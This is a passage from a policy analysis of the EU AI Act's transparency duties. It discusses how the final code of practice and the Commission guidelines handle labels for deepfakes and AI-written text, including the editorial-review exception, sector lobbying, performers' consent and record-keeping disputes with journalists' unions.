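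### What advertisers, game companies and music publishers asked for

Advertisers wanted the lighter rule for their whole sector. A month before the first draft, EASA (2025), the European alliance of advertising self-regulatory bodies, argued that disclosure should take account of the "evidently creative" nature of advertising. The first draft did not adopt this view and named commercials as an example of short audio that needed a spoken disclaimer under the standard rule.

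Under the guidelines, some advertisements may qualify as creative, but content that is exclusively and recognisably commercial does not. The European Commission denies the lighter rule to a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product, and to a realistic synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product. An advertisement that tells an obviously fictional comic story would have a better case. This is a reasonable compromise, because a fake customer's satisfaction with a product can mislead buyers however much creative work went into the scene. However, it leaves agencies to assess each campaign separately.

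Video Games Europe (2026) asked the Commission to exclude games from Article 50, arguing that players know they are looking at a simulation. If disclosure was necessary, the association wanted it to appear in, for example, the credits, store pages, settings, manuals or terms of service. It said repeated overlays would impair play and teach people to ignore them.

The final guidelines partly meet this request. Invented forests and castles in games are not deepfakes, but simulations of real people can be, and those qualify for the lighter rule. This is somewhat at odds with the Commission's view that audience expectations can prevent content from being a deepfake, since a player of a football game knows that the star on the screen is simulated.

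A notice on the store page or opening screen seems compatible with the final code. A notice that appears only in a manual, in the terms of service or deep in a settings menu would not be enough under the guidelines.

IMPF (2026), which represents independent music publishers, asked for more labelling. It wanted AI content to be identified clearly and consistently, with a distinction between works that AI wholly or mainly generated and works in which it only assisted. It argued, among other things, that an advertiser could pay to license a synthetic track without realising that, in IMPF's view, the track carried no enforceable copyright.

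The Act requires a visible label on AI music only when the music is a deepfake. The guidelines place AI music that resembles an existing artist's individual style in the artistic category, so a notice beside the track in a streaming app could be enough. IMPF also wanted to stop platforms from removing labels, but the final code only encourages signatories to work with distributors to preserve the labels.

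The recording industry has since developed its own labels. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) announced voluntary "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels for individual tracks, with support from the independent labels' association IMPALA and the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA. Under IFPI's definitions (2026), an AI lead vocal is enough to make a track "AI-Generated". The system does not yet cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art.

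These labels give listeners the distinction that IMPF asked for, but they do not match the EU icons. If a producer replaces the singer on a human-made recording with a cloned voice, the track is "AI-Generated" under the industry's scheme, while the EU's "AI MODIFIED" icon would describe it better. A listener could therefore see different descriptions of the same song.

### Safeguards for the people depicted

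A performer may object to a digital replica even if the producer labels it clearly. In a congress resolution, the International Federation of Actors (FIA, 2025) complained that AI models make it increasingly possible to replicate performers without their knowledge and consent. It added that many countries were failing to adapt or enforce their copyright and data protection laws adequately.

Measure 4.3 required "appropriate safeguards" for third parties. Bontcheva and colleagues applied this to the people a deepfake depicts, and to the wider public if it deals with politically or socially sensitive topics. The safeguards included a disclaimer about the deceptive element and compliance with other laws, especially those protecting privacy and dignity. These safeguards gave performers little new protection, since the disclaimer would not stop an unwanted replica and the other laws applied anyway.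 For political satire, an extra disclaimer could also conflict with the aim of leaving the work undisturbed.

The final code drops these safeguards from its commitment on creative works. Signatories instead acknowledge in general terms that a label does not release them from other laws, including any requirement to get consent from the people depicted. The guidelines take the same position on the lighter rule. The Italian action over the Mentana deepfakes shows that data protection law can restrict even a satirical programme.

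Neither text gives performers a general right of consent, which would resolve FIA's complaint. A living actor can invoke EU data protection law against an unauthorised replica. The European Commission applies that law only to living people, so a dead actor's family would have to use national rules on the use of a person's image or voice, or any intellectual property rights they hold.

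## AI-written text, editorial review and the duties of media organisations

Article 50(4) is more lenient on text than on images, audio and video, because publishers do not have to label AI-written text if they review it and take responsibility for it. Much of the dispute over this part of the first draft was about how publishers would have to prove that they had done so.

### Which text needs a label

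In its guidelines, the European Commission sets three tests for whether AI-written text comes under the labelling duty.

Text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, at once or over time. Paywalled articles therefore count, but private correspondence, a staff intranet and a small closed messaging group do not. The text must also be meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so both comment pieces and news reports count.

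The third test is whether the subject matters to society, locally or more widely, and merits public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's list includes politics, justice, public health and consumer safety, but it is almost open-ended because its last item covers any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of debate.

The Commission's examples go well beyond newspapers. Unless a human has reviewed the text, a label is required on AI-altered passages in a lifestyle article about diets and disease, a listed company's AI-altered report to investors, and a weather institute's AI-written storm warning. Fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions need no label, but the Commission does not exempt descriptions that make claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. A retailer that uses AI to write thousands of product pages would have to distinguish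 "soft cotton shirt" from "shirt made with 40% less water", which makes a sustainability claim.

A news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user is also outside the scope of the labelling duty, because nobody else can read it, although the same summary on a newspaper's website would be covered. Article 50(1) helps explain the difference, since it separately requires the chatbot's provider to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI.

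An unreviewed AI translation of a news article probably needs a visible label, even though the European Commission treats AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no machine-readable mark. The Commission's examples of the editorial exception include an AI-supported translation that a human has reviewed, which would not need the exception if translations were outside the labelling duty.

### Where the label goes

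Measure 5.2 required signatories to put the icon in a fixed, clear and distinguishable position. Bontcheva and colleagues gave four examples: at the top of the text, beside it, in the colophon (the block of publication details), or after the closing sentence.

A label after the closing sentence is too late for most texts. Measure 5.2 itself repeated the Act's requirement to disclose by the time of first exposure, but someone reading a 1,500-word article would reach the label only after reading the rest, and someone who stopped halfway would never see it. This problem does not arise with a two-sentence storm warning, because readers see all of it at a glance. The draft was stricter about video, for which it did not accept end credits alone.

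In the second draft, the European Commission's *Bozza Codice di condotta su trasparenza contenuti IA* (2026), all the examples of where to put the label had moved to the start of the text. The final code keeps them there, either above or at the top of the text, near the headline, or in a colophon at the beginning. These are only examples, so a label beside the text may still be acceptable if readers notice it immediately. But the guidelines also place first exposure at the start of a text, so there is little support for a label at the end.

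The final code also lets signatories label only the AI-written part where appropriate. If a journalist writes an article and AI adds a summary box, the icon can go on the box. For single words or brief phrases that a label would make hard to read, a notice in the interface is enough. For example, if AI writes the phone alert "Mayor resigns", the publisher could put the notice in its app.

### Two conditions for the exception

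Under the Act, a publisher may leave out the label only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

Commitment 5 described the text that needs a label too narrowly, as text that no human has reviewed and for which nobody has assumed editorial responsibility. The Act requires a label if either human review or editorial responsibility is missing. Measure 5.3 correctly required both for text to be exempt.

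The error matters most for established publishers. If a newspaper's software turns council minutes into articles and posts them before anyone has read them, the Act requires labels because there has been no review, even though the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. Under the wording of Commitment 5, the articles would not need labels. Since a newspaper holds editorial responsibility for practically everything it publishes, it would almost never have to label AI text.

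In the opposite case, which is probably rarer, a volunteer might carefully check the AI-written posts on a website with no identifiable publisher. Those posts need a label too.

The final code repeats the mistake in its definition of "published text". The definition also makes part of Commitment 4 circular, because signatories must describe their pre-publication review of "published text", which the code defines as text without human review. In its guidelines, the European Commission says both conditions must be met. The guidelines are not binding, but the Act joins the conditions with "and", so a publisher that relied on the code's definition would be taking a serious legal risk.

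### What counts as human review

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as the reliability of its sources.

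Organisations outside the media can also use the exception. The European Commission's examples include a research centre's blog after internal peer review, a public safety warning approved by an official, and a company's sustainability report reviewed by compliance staff.

It is not enough to check spelling, to have an editorial policy that exists only on paper, or to have someone quickly approve the text without engaging with its content. The Commission also rules out having a second AI system, however accurate, review and edit the articles while a human checks only the grammar.

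The exception can lapse if AI makes a substantive change to the text after the editor has approved it. The publisher must then label the text or have someone review it again. This could affect a newspaper whose software rewrites approved headlines for search engines or shortens approved articles for phones.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The responsible person, organisation or function must be easy to identify and contact. The Commission allows a website to give these details in its terms and conditions, but it does not allow the label itself to be placed in the terms of use. This is reasonable because readers need the label before they read the text, whereas they need the contact details only if something is wrong.

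The exception fits poorly with the stated purpose of labelling. According to the final code, a label informs people of the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, and an editor's review does not change where a text came from. The exception makes more sense as a rule about accountability, since readers of a reviewed text know whom to hold responsible for errors. However, they cannot tell from a missing label whether a person or an AI system wrote the text. Publishers also have a commercial reason to prefer review to labelling if, as AlgoSoc argued, readers become sceptical of headlines marked "AI generated".

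### Records and the journalists' objection

To use the exception under Measure 5.3, a signatory had to keep at least these records:

- the name, role and contact details of whoever held editorial responsibility;
- an overview of the staff and the organisational and technical arrangements for review before publication, including relevant linguistic or cultural factors;
- the date of review and approval;
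- a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address.

A signatory could write the first two once and update them occasionally. The last two required a new entry for every text.

The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected to this in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026). They argued that the requirements would be hard to carry out and would interfere with press freedom, which both countries' constitutions protect. They wrote that law and press ethics already govern editorial control, and that making extra paperwork a condition of the exception would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. They also said that the proposal would undermine the exemptions for journalism in data protection law.

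The concern about oversight has some merit. During an investigation, an authority could request a dated log of approvals and see which articles a newsroom had produced with AI and when an editor had cleared each one. However, Measure 5.3 did not require the editor's reasons, earlier versions or sources, and even a note on the nature of the review was optional.

The unions proposed that certain media outlets with legal responsibility for their content should be presumed to exercise editorial control. They noted that Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law on media services, already identifies a similar group. The presumption would be workable if an authority could rebut it with evidence. If it were absolute, legal responsibility alone would satisfy both of the AI Act's conditions for these outlets, and a newspaper that posted AI-written articles overnight without anyone reading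 them would not have to label them.

The drafters accepted much of the criticism. The second draft removed the approval date and the version reference, and let media organisations subject to professional editorial standards rely on their existing processes. It also stated that the procedures should not affect editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources.

The European Commission's final code goes further and lets media service providers, as defined in the European Media Freedom Act, use the exception by applying their existing review procedures and professional standards. These providers must already be subject to editorial standards and to a system of regulation or self-regulation, so an AI content farm could not qualify simply by calling itself a news site. All other signatories need a policy that names the responsible person and describes their review arrangements and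 staff. They must also publish a contact, but they do not have to document the review of individual texts.

This is close to what the unions wanted, but it is not a full presumption. A newspaper may rely on its procedures only if it applies them, and a procedure that allows articles to be published unread cannot satisfy the Act.

The European Commission answers the wider complaint about burden by saying that the code adds no administrative burden beyond the Act's own requirements. This is easier to defend for the final code than for the first draft, which called for a log of approvals that Article 50(4) does not mention. A publisher that claims an exception will probably still have to show that it applies.

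Without a record for each text, outsiders will find the exception harder to check. The version reference would have let an inspector compare the approved article with the published one for changes made after sign-off. In July, the guidelines made such changes decisive for whether the exception applies, a month after the final code was published without the reference.

An inspector can still judge whether the claimed review is plausible. If a website publishes 400 AI-written articles a day and has two editors who each work eight hours, they have 2.4 minutes per article, which is hardly enough to read a long article, let alone check its facts. The same calculation would not reveal that a newspaper publishing ten such articles a day had failed to review one of them.

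### A council report in three formats

Suppose a local newspaper uses AI to draft a report on a council meeting. An editor compares the draft with the minutes, corrects a misreported vote result and approves the article. The newspaper illustrates it with a photorealistic AI picture of the councillors in session and offers an audio version in a clone of its podcast presenter's voice.

The text needs no label, because the editor checked its substance and the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. If the editor had corrected only the spelling, the article would need a label at the top. If the website's software later added an AI summary, someone would have to review the summary or the newspaper would have to label it.

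The picture is a deepfake because readers of a news report would take it for a photograph of the meeting. The lighter rule for creative works does not apply to news, so the picture needs the standard label even though the editor approved it.

The audio version is also a deepfake, like the podcast with cloned presenters in the Commission's example. The recording needs a spoken disclaimer, and the audio player should show the icon. The newspaper could avoid both by asking the presenter to read the article, or perhaps by using an obviously synthetic voice.

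The three answers would have been the same under the first draft, but the newspaper would also have had to record when the editor approved the text and which version was final. Under the final code, it can rely on its normal editorial procedure. If the council were a signatory and published the AI-drafted report itself, it would need a written review policy and a published contact to use the exception, because it is not a media service provider.

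Readers who see an AI label on the page's picture but none on its article may wrongly conclude that a journalist wrote the article. Pawelczyk and colleagues found added trust in unlabelled images, which may extend to unlabelled text, although they did not test this.

### Why editorial standards do not exempt deepfakes

Broadcasters wanted the Commission to give more weight to editorial standards for audio and video as well. In their June 2026 letter, ACT and the other associations wrote that media companies already work under strict standards, regulatory oversight and human editorial responsibility. They warned that too many labels would make trusted programmes look unreliable. The CISPA survey gives this worry some support, since true claims lost credibility when they appeared with a labelled AI image. The EBU listed recognition of existing editorial standards among the coalition's main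 requests.

The Act leaves little room for this, because its editorial exception covers only text. That limit makes sense. Readers know that an article is somebody's account of a meeting, which an editor can correct. But they treat a photograph or recording as evidence of how the meeting looked or sounded, and an editor's approval does not make a fake one authentic.

The broadcasters also asked the European Commission to judge deception by the average viewer, but the final guidelines still take account of people who are easier to mislead. They wanted the definition of a deepfake to exclude minor changes to content as well as minor technical changes, and the Commission's allowance for minor edits covers both.

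### Training, error reports and corrections

Commitment 2 applied to both deepfakes and text. It would have required every signatory, including news organisations, to set up a system for managing its labels. The final code keeps the commitment's outline but makes several parts optional.

| Duty | First draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Up-to-date record of labelling practice, with concrete examples | Process and documentation in proportion to the signatory's size; examples optional |
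| Training | Required, on at least five topics | Staff awareness required; training encouraged |
| Error reports | Confidential and secure channel for outside parties and individuals | Channel encouraged, using existing mechanisms where appropriate |
| Correction | Without undue delay once the signatory confirms the error | Without undue delay, after a substantiated report |
| Cooperation | With authorities and others with an interest in checking labels, such as media regulators, platforms and fact-checkers | With the competent authorities, as the law requires |

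The five training topics were when the law requires disclosure, how to use the taxonomy and icon, how to treat creative works and reviewed text, accessibility, and how to correct errors. Most of the softening came in the second draft, which turned training and the reporting channel into recommendations. The final code added that media service providers may use their existing procedures to meet the documentation duty, if these comply with the Act and the rest of the commitment.

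Lighter paperwork makes sense for a small publisher that rarely uses AI. Narrowing the duty to cooperate also protects newsrooms, which under the first draft would have had to deal with any third party with an interest in assessing their labels. The weaker reporting channel is harder to justify. A viewer who spots an unlabelled deepfake can often point to something in the picture, but a reader cannot tell from an unlabelled article whether an editor checked it. The publisher's own staff and freelancers are the most likely to know. The first draft would have given them a confidential way to report a missing label, whereas the final code does not guarantee confidentiality and requires signatories to review only substantiated reports.
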